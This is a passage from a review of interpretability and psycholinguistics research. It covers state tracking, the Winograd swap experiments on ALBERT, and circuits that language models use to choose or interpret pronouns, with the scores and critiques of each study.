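In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) made the task more like ordinary text by turning the shuffles into Python sessions, in which commands swap the values of five variables and an occasional print command reveals part of the current state. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands, using the usual next-token prediction. It could follow the swaps when a print command came after every one, but its accuracy fell quickly as the spacing between prints grew to four commands. When the commands made arbitrary rearrangements instead of swaps, it didn't learn the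 task.

Siems and colleagues also trained two models of equal size from scratch, a transformer and a recurrent network called DeltaNet, which uses a simplified update that a computer can calculate for many words in parallel. Only DeltaNet learned to track the variables, and it also handled sessions of 128 commands, twice as long as any it had seen in training. This suggests that a method a transformer could use in principle may be hard for it to learn when the text rarely states the situation outright, though it doesn't show that larger transformers would fail.

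### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get around its limited depth by writing out intermediate steps. Many current models do this before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Each token they write becomes part of their input, so they can use it when they run through all their layers again to produce the next one. For the swaps above, a model could write "key, ring, coin", then "key, coin, ring", and so on. It can work out each line from the previous line and one swap, however long the sequence is.

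Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a slightly idealised transformer that writes intermediate tokens can follow any process with a finite number of states, as long as the number of those tokens can grow in proportion to the input. Shuffling five objects is such a process, with 120 possible arrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can still solve only problems in TC⁰. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and note that most modern language models use this kind of intermediate reasoning.

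But a model that writes out the swaps after reading a story may not have tracked them while reading. It may have worked them out from the text only once it had a question to answer. When researchers compare models with human readers by surprisal, the model processes the text in a single pass and writes nothing, so the depth limit applies in full.

### How many updates a pronoun needs

Very few pronouns come near that limit. In the sentence about Paul and George, nothing changes hands, and the hard part is knowing how telephone calls work. Even a story with a dozen relevant events would take only four rounds of pairwise combination.

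Interpreting a pronoun can depend on a long chain of updates. Merrill and colleagues give an example in which five people each have a coin, all the coins are dimes except Carl's, and Alice and Carl trade. If we add thirty more trades and then "He was stuck with the odd coin", a reader who has missed a single trade may pick the wrong man. This is hard because the descriptions of the trades don't specify which coin changes hands. In the box stories that researchers often give to language models, a sentence such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" specifies both the object and its destination, and Merrill and colleagues point out that this version isn't among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most stories are probably more like the box stories than the coin example.

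People would soon lose track of the coins too. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave readers 40 seconds for a short story and then asked where an object had ended up. Readers were right 87% of the time when the story had one object in one place, but only 65% when three objects moved among three places. A transformer with too few layers to track a long shuffle could therefore still follow more of it than a human reader does.

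So a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out situation models in transformers, at least for the stories people normally read. But the permutation experiments can't show whether ordinary language models update a situation as they read. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that Li and colleagues show that transformers can have the machinery for this, but not that they acquire it from natural text or use it to understand a story. Li and colleagues also leave the question open. Tang and colleagues found no step-by-step updating in pretrained models reading box stories. They suspect that a running record does little to help the models when each sentence names the object being moved.

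## The Winograd experiment: tracing a context word to a pronoun

Interpreting "he" in the sentence about Paul and George requires hardly any updating but some knowledge of telephone calls. Yamakoshi and colleagues asked whether language models have learned to build an implicit situation model for sentences like this. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word near the end, such as "successful" and "available", and traced that word's influence through ALBERT to the pronoun's position.

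A program can interpret a pronoun in a single sentence correctly for the wrong reason. Simovic and Chambers (2023), in *The Pragmatics of Characters’ Mental Perspectives in Pronominal Reference Resolution*, cite Jones and Bergen's finding that readers of "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke" take "it" to be the vase 95% of the time. But "it" is also the vase if the vase falls on the rock, so a program could get both sentences right just by connecting "broke" with "vase". In a Winograd pair, the right answer changes between the two sentences, so no single association of that kind gets both right.

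A proper Winograd pair should also not be solvable from subtler statistical cues. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the original conditions, but also reviews work showing that some of the 273 original items don't meet it. By 2019, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge (Abstract Reprint)* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues), a number of transformer-based systems fine-tuned on such problems had passed 90% accuracy. WinoGrande, a newer collection of about 44,000 crowdsourced items, was therefore filtered by an algorithm to remove those that were easy to guess.

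### Four versions of each pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues used 200 pairs, 38 from the original challenge and 162 from WinoGrande. They chose pairs in which the verb after the pronoun shows whether its subject is singular or plural, and adjusted the wording so that both sentences had the same number of tokens. Every position in one sentence then has a counterpart in the other, which makes it possible to swap activations between them. Each pair came in four versions. In the examples below, the blank stands for the hidden pronoun:

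| Version | Example | What tells the sentences apart |
|---|---|---|
| Context cue | Paul tried to call George but \_\_\_ wasn't successful / available | Knowledge of the situation |
| Context plus syntax | They tried to call George but \_\_\_ weren't successful / wasn't available | Knowledge, or the number of the verb |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but \_\_\_ weren't / wasn't [hidden word] | The number of the verb |
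| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but \_\_\_ wasn't accessible / available | Nothing, since the answer is George in both |

The syntax-only version is the most important control. A model needs some way to connect a pronoun to a noun in any sentence that has a pronoun. If ALBERT handled the syntax-only sentences with the same components in the same way, those components would not be specific to situations. The combined version shows what the model does when grammar alone is enough to interpret the pronoun. The synonyms are used to check that a swap doesn't change the answer merely because the two sentences contain different words.

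### Scores in 2023 and since

Yamakoshi and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The strict score counts a pair only if the model prefers the right name in both sentences. The weak score only requires the changed word to shift the preference in the right direction. Suppose a model favours Paul by four to one when the last word is "successful" and by two to one when it is "available". The pair doesn't count towards the strict score, because the model prefers Paul both times, but it counts towards the weak score, because "available" shifts the preference towards George. A model that ignored the changed word would get a strict score of 0%, and chance for the weak score is 50%.

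| | Strict | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | not available |
| GPT-4 with written-out reasoning | 67.3% | not available |
| People | 94.1% | not available |

These scores are for the context-cue version. ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest ALBERT model, reached 88.5% on the strict measure when it needed only the verb's number (singular or plural), so its trouble was with interpreting the situation, not with filling gaps in general.

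The gap between GPT-4 and people depends on how answers are scored. Each sentence got about 20 answers from a pool of 199 people, and 87% of those individual answers were right, compared with 82% for GPT-4 with reasoning. The human strict score is higher than 87%, presumably because it uses the majority answer to each sentence.

The GPT-4 in the table is a version from March 2023, and its scores are out of date. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 200 original Winograd items, removed five with badly written questions, and tested the leading models of January 2025 on the other 195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three wrong, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting got five, and two versions of GPT-4o got 10 and 12. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the original items are no longer much use for testing the best ones.

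In one item, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen. The association between "ink" and "pen" may have been enough to cause the error.

Another explanation for high scores on the original items is that many models have seen them before. Gevers and colleagues note that one large collection of training text contains 58% of the items. To see how much the exact wording matters, they paraphrased Winograd-type sentences so that the gap came at the end. On a sample of 100 original items, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 88% to 66%. On 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, its score fell from 79% to 70%, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

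Part of the drop may come from the scoring, though. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues used the standard method, which puts each candidate into the gap and measures how probable the rest of the sentence becomes. When the gap is at the end, nothing follows it, so they measured the probability of the candidate itself. They suspect the new measure is stricter. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, similarly concludes from other evidence that language models do well on the standard tests of pronouns and other coreference, but often fail when somebody alters the context slightly in a way that shouldn't confuse a human reader. Both studies used open models that are now well behind the best, and Gevers and colleagues' models answered without writing out any reasoning.

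ALBERT was therefore a weak solver even in 2023. Yamakoshi and colleagues chose it because it was the best model they tested whose internals they could examine, and because larger models might have developed further in the same way.

### Measuring the effect of a swap

To find out where in ALBERT the adjective matters, they swapped activations between the two sentences of a pair and computed an odds ratio. The odds are the probability of the right name in the gap divided by the probability of the wrong one, and the odds ratio is

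$$E = \frac{\text{odds before the swap}}{\text{odds after the swap}}$$

The probabilities below are invented. They show one swap at one position, made in both directions.

| Sentence | P(Paul) | P(George) | Odds for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "successful", before the swap | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |
| "successful", after the swap | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| "available", before the swap | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
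| "available", after the swap | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 in the first sentence and 2.5 ÷ 1 = 2.5 in the second. Yamakoshi and colleagues average the two directions. On a logarithmic scale these ratios are 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, 1.15, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.2.

The swap's odds ratio of 3.2 is easier to judge next to the effect of changing the word itself. Replacing "successful" with "available" takes the odds for Paul from 3 to 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4. That is an odds ratio of 7.5, or 2.01 on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, the swap had a bit more than half the effect of changing the word. A ratio below 1 for the swap would mean that the component had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

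Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can make small random differences look like large effects when the model assigns both names very low probabilities. For example, odds of 3 could come from probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 or from 0.0006 and 0.0002.

### From the adjective to the gap

They first swapped the whole vector at one position and one layer at a time. These analyses use only the 58 pairs that ALBERT got right in both the context-cue and syntax-only versions.

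Swapping the vector at the adjective had a large effect on the answer in the early layers, as it had to, and this effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. By then the information had moved to other positions. Swaps at the gap began to affect the answer at layer 6, swaps at the other words at layer 7, and swaps at the two candidates at layer 9. In the example that Yamakoshi and colleagues plot, the early effects appear at "tried to call" and at a comma. They suggest that the comma may be a neutral place to collect information about a whole phrase.

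(They also describe information as reaching the other words before it reaches the gap. Going by the layers at which the effects became significant, the gap was one layer ahead, so the order of those two steps is uncertain.)

Information about number agreement seemed to go straight from "weren't" or "wasn't" to the gap. In the syntax-only version, the gap had the largest effect from about layer 7 onwards, and the other positions had little effect. In the context-cue version, by contrast, the candidates still had a larger effect than the gap at layer 11. When a sentence contained both cues, the gap had the largest effect from the same layer as it did with grammar alone. Swaps between synonyms had no significant effect anywhere.

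Next, Yamakoshi and colleagues looked at individual attention heads. ALBERT has an unusual design that makes this easier, because all its layers share the same weights. Head 8 in one layer is the same head as head 8 in the next, so it makes sense to follow it through the network. For each of the 64 heads they swapped the output, and also the query, key and value vectors separately. In 23 heads, swapping the output had a significant effect for at least one layer and one type of position, and 11 of these passed a much stricter threshold. Five heads illustrate the route they propose:

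| Step | Head | Swap that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| From the adjective to neutral positions | 8 | Its value at the adjective (layer 10) |
| From the adjective to neutral positions | 11 | Its value at the adjective (layer 6) |
| Into the two candidates | 45 | Its output at the candidates (layer 8) |
| Into the two candidates | 53 | Its output at the candidates (layer 11) |
| From the candidates to the gap | 60 | Its key at the candidates (layer 11) |

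In the Paul and George example, heads 8 and 11 would copy information about "available" to neutral positions such as a comma. Heads 45 and 53 would then add it to the vectors at "Paul" and "George", making those vectors depend on the adjective. In the last layer, head 60 would gather information for the gap. It would take more from "George" because the keys at the two names reflect the adjective, so ALBERT would predict "George".

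The swaps support each of these links separately, but not the whole chain. An attention head can only use what earlier layers have written. Given the reported layers, head 45 at layer 8 can't be passing on what head 8 moved at layer 10, and head 60 can't be reading what head 53 wrote in the same layer. The chain may still hold, because the heads are active at several layers. In one example, head 8 had an effect at the comma around layer 8. Path patching could show whether head 45 depends on head 8.

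The two routes also share some heads. In a syntax-only example, head 8 mainly moved information from the verb to the gap. But in earlier layers, many heads affected the answer only in the context-cue version, especially at the neutral positions, while several affected it only in the syntax-only version at the gap. Yamakoshi and colleagues call this pattern "highly exploratory". They suggest that a verb's number can act on the gap directly, whereas the model has to combine the adjective with other parts of the sentence first, which may mean constructing and consulting "a rudimentary situation model".

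### A situation model or word association?

A model that had learned only which words tend to occur together might use much the same route. In one of the 200 pairs, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is empty in one sentence and full in the other. If ALBERT's training text mentioned empty bottles more often than empty cups, and full cups more often than full bottles, ALBERT could compare the adjective with each noun and pick the better match without representing the pouring. Information would still have to travel from the adjective to the nouns. Number agreement would still take the shorter route, because "weren't" needs a plural subject whatever the nouns are. The contrast between the two routes therefore shows that ALBERT treats meaning and grammar differently, but not that it represents a situation.

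Yamakoshi and colleagues raise the problem of lexical shortcuts and give two replies. First, their WinoGrande pairs come from the filtered part of the collection. Second, they tested how well they could guess the answer by choosing the candidate whose embedding, the vector a word has before any layer processes it, was more similar to the adjective's. This got both sentences right in only 15.5% or 16.5% of the 200 pairs, depending on the similarity measure. Of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved in the context-cue version, the method solved 9 or 10.

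So simple similarity between two words probably doesn't explain most of ALBERT's correct answers. But that doesn't rule out associations that appear only after a few layers or that involve several words. For example, ALBERT might have learned that "available" describes whoever comes after "call". The synonyms don't rule this out either, because "accessible" and "available" would have the same associations.

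A sentence such as "Paul missed a call from George because he wasn't available" would be a better test. George still comes after "call", but the person who wasn't available is now Paul. If ALBERT switched to Paul, and the swaps showed that the information about "available" now favoured Paul's name, a learned association between "available" and the word after "call" could not explain the switch.

The result is harder to generalise because ALBERT's input had a gap in place of the pronoun, and the model had to choose a name to fill it. People don't normally write sentences like "Paul tried to call George but George wasn't available". The procedure measures which name fits the situation, which is a large part of interpreting "he", but it doesn't test how a model processes the word "he" itself.

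The 58 pairs are also a small and selective sample. Yamakoshi and colleagues had a good reason to select pairs that ALBERT got right, since they wanted to know how the model succeeds. They also found similar effects in pairs that it got right only on the weak measure. But a model that gets fewer than a third of the pairs right may be solving the ones with the strongest word associations.

It is also unclear how much of this depends on ALBERT's shared weights. A head that is reused in every layer may perform several functions that different heads would perform in another model. The largest RoBERTa model, which doesn't share weights, showed a similar pattern across layers, but the smaller models showed different ones. Yamakoshi and colleagues picked out the RoBERTa head with the strongest effect in each layer, which shows that some heads carry the information but not that they form the same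 chain. RoBERTa-large also solved only 25 of the 200 pairs on the strict measure.

The hardest objection to settle is about what counts as a situation model. Nobody can list everything about a situation, a difficulty John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as the frame problem. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that an "extremely minimal" situation model may be enough to interpret a pronoun. This is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test. If it is enough to represent that George may or may not be free, then a situation model of the phone call is not very different from a well-learned association about phone calls. Yamakoshi and colleagues propose studying tasks that need richer interpretations, and the step-by-step reasoning that larger models write out.

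The researchers call their study preliminary and write that it "still remains to be seen" whether the circuit is evidence of a real situation model. The swaps are good evidence that the adjective influences ALBERT's choice by way of the two candidates, and that number agreement mostly doesn't work this way. But they only show where the information goes, not what it represents. Nobody has tested whether the vector at "George" represents a man who is out, or only a name that goes well with "available".

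### Causal models and questions of perspective

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a causal model, and a repeat would need a different design. In a causal model, "available" comes too late to change the vectors at "Paul", "George" or "he", so it can't affect the pronoun through the two candidates. Yamakoshi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole sentence followed by a question about who wasn't available. A repeat would have to trace the adjective's effect on the answer to such a question. Dang and colleagues, and Trinley and colleagues, have traced how causal models choose a pronoun, but in their texts the earlier wording settles the choice without knowledge of the situation.

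Another kind of sentence suits causal models better, because the word that changes comes before the pronoun. Simovic and Chambers (2026), in *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities’ Prominence in Discourse*, asked 60 people about sentences in which Max asks Gerald whether "he" understood the assignment correctly. Readers took "he" to be Gerald 87.5% of the time when Gerald was Max's son, but Max 85.8% of the time when Gerald was Max's tutor. People normally ask others about things they are likely to know, and a tutor can judge whether a student has understood.

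Tutors usually understand assignments, so a model that relied on simple word association would connect "tutor" with "understood" and wrongly choose Gerald.

Readers could instead be relying on a habit about the verbs "tell" and "ask". Other experiments in the same series make this unlikely:

| Sentence | "She" is the first woman |
|---|---|
| Madeline told Anna that she remembers when the lecture starts. | 99.4% |
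| Madeline asked Anna if she remembers when the lecture starts. | 0.6% |
| Stella told Emily that she could have another slice of cake. | 4.2% |
| Stella asked Emily if she could have another slice of cake. | 91.4% |

The verbs are the same in both halves of the table, but the preferences reverse, because people tell others what they themselves remember but give permission to the person they are talking to. In a large collection of fiction, "she" or "he" referred to the first person mentioned in 74% of sentences with "told" and to the second in 88% of those with "asked", so readers' judgements about Madeline and Anna were also more clear-cut than the general pattern would predict. A language model could still have learned more specific patterns, such as one for "told" followed by "could". It would need very many to match human readers, because a sentence of background can also shift the preference.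 In one example, Molly asked Hana if "she" had enough cash for a sandwich. Readers chose Molly 68% of the time when they had first learned that she didn't know Japanese money and that Hana was her tour guide, compared with 10% after a neutral background.

Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025) tested language models on this kind of sentence in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*. In their version, Mary asks either her daughter Sally or her tutor if "she" understood the assignment. They compare the models' choices with human judgements, look for the layers whose activations affect the choice, and perturb those activations to confirm the effect. They also follow models through training to find out when a simple preference for the subject of the sentence appears and when more flexible inference replaces or joins it. If the flexible inference came much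 later and depended on different layers, that would suggest it is more than a refinement of the simple preference. The test is promising, but the published version is a one-page abstract that doesn't name the models, give figures or report how the models did.

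## How language models choose which pronoun to use

Two studies from 2026 trace how causal language models choose a pronoun for someone already mentioned in the text. Dang and colleagues ask why a model continues "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "them", but a matching sentence about Mary and her bike with "her". Trinley and colleagues ask whether a model keeps calling a technician "they" after the text has called somebody else "she". A reader could choose the pronoun in both cases from a representation of the people involved, but a model might use a simpler method.

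### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching, is the template for such studies. It examines how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

A reader knows that John is the giver, so Mary must be the receiver. GPT-2 small seems to use a rule that involves no giving at all: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Working back from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry this out, in three main steps:

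1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last word, other heads pick up this signal and steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group copies the name that still gets attention, which is "Mary".

If the model relies on this rule, it should do worse when both names occur twice, and it did. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink raised errors from 0.7% to 23%, although the sentence doesn't change who gives or receives the drink. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered errors to 0.4%.

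In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) shows that a transformer with only one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs can learn a version of the task made up only of names. It got every item right. One head raises the scores of both names. The other raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one, so the two heads' effects on the wrong name roughly cancel out. The model trained on all 60 possible sequences, so this doesn't show that it could handle new names.

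Wang and colleagues also found that a circuit can be hard to identify. Theirs reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when they disabled the heads that copy the name, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. The researchers left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model couldn't do the task without them.

### Mary and her sister, Mary and her bike

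People are more willing to call two things "they" when the things are alike. After "Mary and her dog came to the shop", it is easier to continue with "she". Using "with" instead of "and" to join the two also makes a plural pronoun less likely.

Dang and colleagues looked for both preferences in about 350 prompts. They took the probability of the plural pronoun, subtracted that of the singular one, and fitted a regression. Its coefficients give these estimates:

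| Who John saw | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

All the differences are in the same direction as they are for people. But in the bike prompts, the model may avoid "them" either because Mary and a bike don't make a natural group or because the verbs, such as "wave at" and "laugh at", don't suit objects. If John photographed Mary and her bike instead, "them" would be fine, so a model that still avoided it would be responding to the word "bike" regardless of what John was doing.

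For the patching, Dang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts like the one about the sister and 300 matching ones like the one about the bike, and kept only the sister prompts that the model continued with a plural. The main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads each. Only one layer's attention, at layer 23, affected the output directly. Tracing back from there, they arrived at three groups of heads:

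| Group | Main heads | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | Layer 13, head 6 | From "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" |
| Plurality formation | Layer 17, head 9 | From "at" to all of "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" when a bike follows |
| Pronoun selection | Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | From "at" to both "Mary" and "sister", or mainly to "Mary" in the bike prompts |

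On their account, the plurality head computes whether the two form a group and passes the result to the selection heads, which select a pronoun. The model favoured the plural more when the selection heads gave more attention to "sister" relative to "Mary", with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77.

If this is right, the model does something like opening a discourse referent for the pair, but the swaps don't quite establish that. The swaps that mattered at the selection heads replaced the keys and values at "sister" with those at "bike", the word that differs between the two prompts. This may only replace a person with a thing, which would have the same effect on a head that simply detected whether the second noun was a person.

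The reported attention patterns also don't fully explain how the plurality head affects the selection heads. Path patching suggests that the plurality head changes the value at "sister". But Dang and colleagues describe the head attending from "at", and a causal model can't send information from "at" back to an earlier word. So the head must also be doing something at "sister".

There is also little sign that the model forms the group while it reads. Swaps had a considerable effect only at the changed word and the last word, not at the comma or "he" in between. This fits query-time retrieval better than a stored entry for the pair, although swapping one component at a time can miss information that the model stores in several places.

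The prompts with "with" show that the plurality head responds to more than the kind of noun. In "Mary with her sister", the second noun still refers to a person, but the head barely responds to it. So the simplest explanation needs two checks, one for a noun that refers to a person and one for the word "and". The model can make both checks from the wording, without representing what John saw.

Dang and colleagues found the same attention patterns with a second sentence frame, and similar ones in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. These are all very small models by current standards. The study covers only pairs joined within one phrase, and it doesn't establish whether the circuit is used only for reference or what the MLPs do. Changing a late MLP strongly affects the probability of "them", so that MLP could help determine whether two people are treated as a group.

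### A train that the text doesn't mention

A stricter test would use objects that are grouped by what happens to them. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, had already tried this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In their example, the model has to complete a sentence that stops after "and sent". The sentence says that an engineer either attached an engine to a boxcar or detached it. People use "it" more often after "attached" than after "detached", and they mostly mean the train. Like Gernsbacher's plates, the train is not mentioned in the text, so a reader has to infer it from the situation.

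The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average probabilities over 44 such pairs. For the last two rows, the researchers added "the" to the prompt so the model had to name an object.

| Continuation | After attaching | After detaching |
|---|---|---|
| "it" | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| "them" | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| The whole, such as "train" | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| The likelier of the two parts | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The pronouns go the wrong way, since "it" is more likely after detaching. The nouns go the right way, and strongly. The model names the train when the parts are joined and a part when they aren't, so the verb clearly affects which objects it treats as available. (The selection of sentences helped a little, because the researchers kept only those where the whole was among the model's 15 likeliest next words after attaching.)

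The models did worse when asked about the pronoun directly. When asked to list everything "it" could refer to, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B rarely mentioned the whole. When asked whether "it" could be the train, both answered yes about 60% of the time after attaching, but Aya did so nearly as often after detaching. The situation seems to influence what these models write next, but they don't seem to use it reliably when answering questions.

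### They, she or he

The technician study uses a task that Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. Each text refers to one person with a pronoun, may then refer to another person with a different pronoun, and finally mentions the first person again with the pronoun left blank. Two people who tried 600 items got 99.8% right. Adding a single sentence about another person cut the accuracy of the language models of the time by 34 percentage points on average.

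In Trinley and colleagues' example, the technician thinks that "they" have been having a bad day, and the customer feels energetic, because "she" had slept deeply. Then comes the sentence to complete: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." Each of the three hypotheses gives a different answer:

| Hypothesis | What determines the pronoun | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The pronoun the text gave the technician | they |
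| Recency | The last pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model uses for technicians when it has no context | he |

"Stereotype" is a loose name for the third one. With no context, OLMo-2-1B chose "he" even for a secretary, and Llama-3.1-70B chose "they" for most occupations, including technicians. For Llama-3.1-70B, binding and stereotype would give the same answer here.

Trinley and colleagues presented the texts as multiple-choice questions with three options, so guessing would score about 33%. These are the percentages of correct answers:

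| Model | Nobody else mentioned | One other person |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4 | 42.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6 | 46.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4 | 63.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2 | 74.2 |

The averages combine very different results for subjects and objects. When the gap was a subject, as in the sentence about the repair, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B got every item right, even with the customer present. When it was an object, as with "him", they got 49% and 70% right, respectively. A model that keeps a record of the technician's pronoun should do equally well in both cases. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, if the models had to pick "he", "she" or "they" for a gap that needs "him", "her" or "them".

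### Testing the three hypotheses

Trinley and colleagues built three sets of 14,400 text pairs to distinguish between the hypotheses. In one set, the second text of each pair calls the technician "she" and mentions nobody else, so binding and recency both give "she", while the stereotype is still "he". If copying part of the model's activations from this text to the one with the customer changes the answer to "he", that part carried the stereotype. The other two sets isolate recency and binding in the same way.

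Distributed alignment search identified a part of the activations corresponding to each hypothesis in all six models searched. At the best layer, swapping one of these parts between inputs changed the answer as predicted 60 to 100% of the time. Only the part for recency was clearly separate from the others.

They then asked how the three combine. Their mixture model gives each pronoun *a* a score:

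$$\text{score}(a) = w_B\,[a=b] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s]$$

Here *b*, *r* and *s* are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the weights in the technician text are 2 for binding, 1 for recency and 0.5 for stereotype. Then the probabilities are 63% for "they", 23% for "she" and 14% for "he". If the technician's stereotype also predicted "she", the recency and stereotype weights would add together, making "she" more likely.

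Trinley and colleagues report that the mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. This figure is a similarity between two sets of probabilities, not the share of answers the mixture predicts correctly. The similarity is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they don't overlap, but it can be high even when they favour different pronouns. If one set gives "they" 60%, "she" 30% and "he" 10%, and the other swaps the figures for "they" and "she", the similarity is still about 0.93.

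They also conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the models' pronoun choices, because leaving binding out of the mixture usually made little difference. The formula gives a reason to doubt this. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 0, −1 and −1.5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.5. A mixture without binding can therefore favor "they" by giving negative weights to the terms for "she" and "he". Whenever the three hypotheses give three different answers, the recency and stereotype terms can reproduce whatever the binding term adds.

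The accuracies also suggest that binding matters in the better models. When a customer intervenes, Gemma-2-9B gets 80% right, even though the most recent pronoun is always wrong and a stereotype can't be right very often with three pronouns to choose from.

### Two ways to copy a pronoun

Trinley and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved, starting from a distinction between two kinds of copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). Some heads copy individual tokens, which a model needs to repeat nonsense, and others copy whole words as units of meaning, which helps with translation. Trinley and colleagues suggest that recency uses token copying, while binding and stereotype use word copying because both retrieve a pronoun together with an occupation.

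To find the attention heads that retrieve the technician's pronoun, the researchers reversed the order of the sentences about the technician and the customer and swapped activations between the two versions. Disabling 11 of the heads they identified in OLMo-2-1B cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling the identified heads made no more difference than disabling random ones. In the example they print, the technician is "he", which most of the models would have chosen anyway. With a text like that, a correct answer could come from a stereotype rather than from a link made in the text.

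Copying the latest pronoun was spread across more heads. It took disabling 72 heads to lower OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 80% to 44%. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, disabling a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two routes compete, so that weakening one lets the other determine the pronoun. Each of these tests used only 50 texts.

### Competition and a single model of the situation

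Using several mechanisms for one task doesn't by itself rule out a coherent representation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), whose *Mixing Mechanisms* inspired the mixture, also found three mechanisms at work when a model looks up who loves pie in a list of people and foods. In ordinary text, all three lead to the same person, so they are more like backups than conflicting mechanisms. They lead to different people only when researchers alter the activations.

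The mechanisms differ on the technician text even without any intervention. A reader with separate entries for the technician and the customer would look up the technician's pronoun, "they", and the customer's "she" would have no effect. In the mixture, "she" always has some influence, which the evidence for "they" can outweigh but not remove.

Competing cues affect human readers too, but a clear situation normally overrides them, as with the man who needed a scapegoat. People hardly ever make the technician mistake. The smaller models here contain the link between the technician and "they" but often fail to use it. This is evidence against the claim that one record of the situation determines their choice.

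### Choosing a pronoun and interpreting one

Both studies measure which pronoun a model produces, whereas a reader is given the pronoun and has to work out who it refers to. In the technician text, the last sentence names the technician, so the model only has to choose which pronoun to use.

Choosing a pronoun can be harder for a model than interpreting one. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 models on both tasks and found accuracy about 20 points lower when they had to supply a pronoun than when they had to say whom one referred to. Gautam's explanation is that supplying a pronoun takes more steps: the model must learn which pronoun goes with whom, work out whom the gap refers to, and then produce the right form. So a model that calls the technician "she" instead of "they" might still understand "they"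 when it reads it.

The study of Mary and her sister has the reverse problem. If a model continues "he waved at" with "her", the pronoun could refer to either woman, and its probability is the same whichever is meant. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* for sentences such as "John praised Bill. He", so they asked four models directly either who would be mentioned next or who "he" was.

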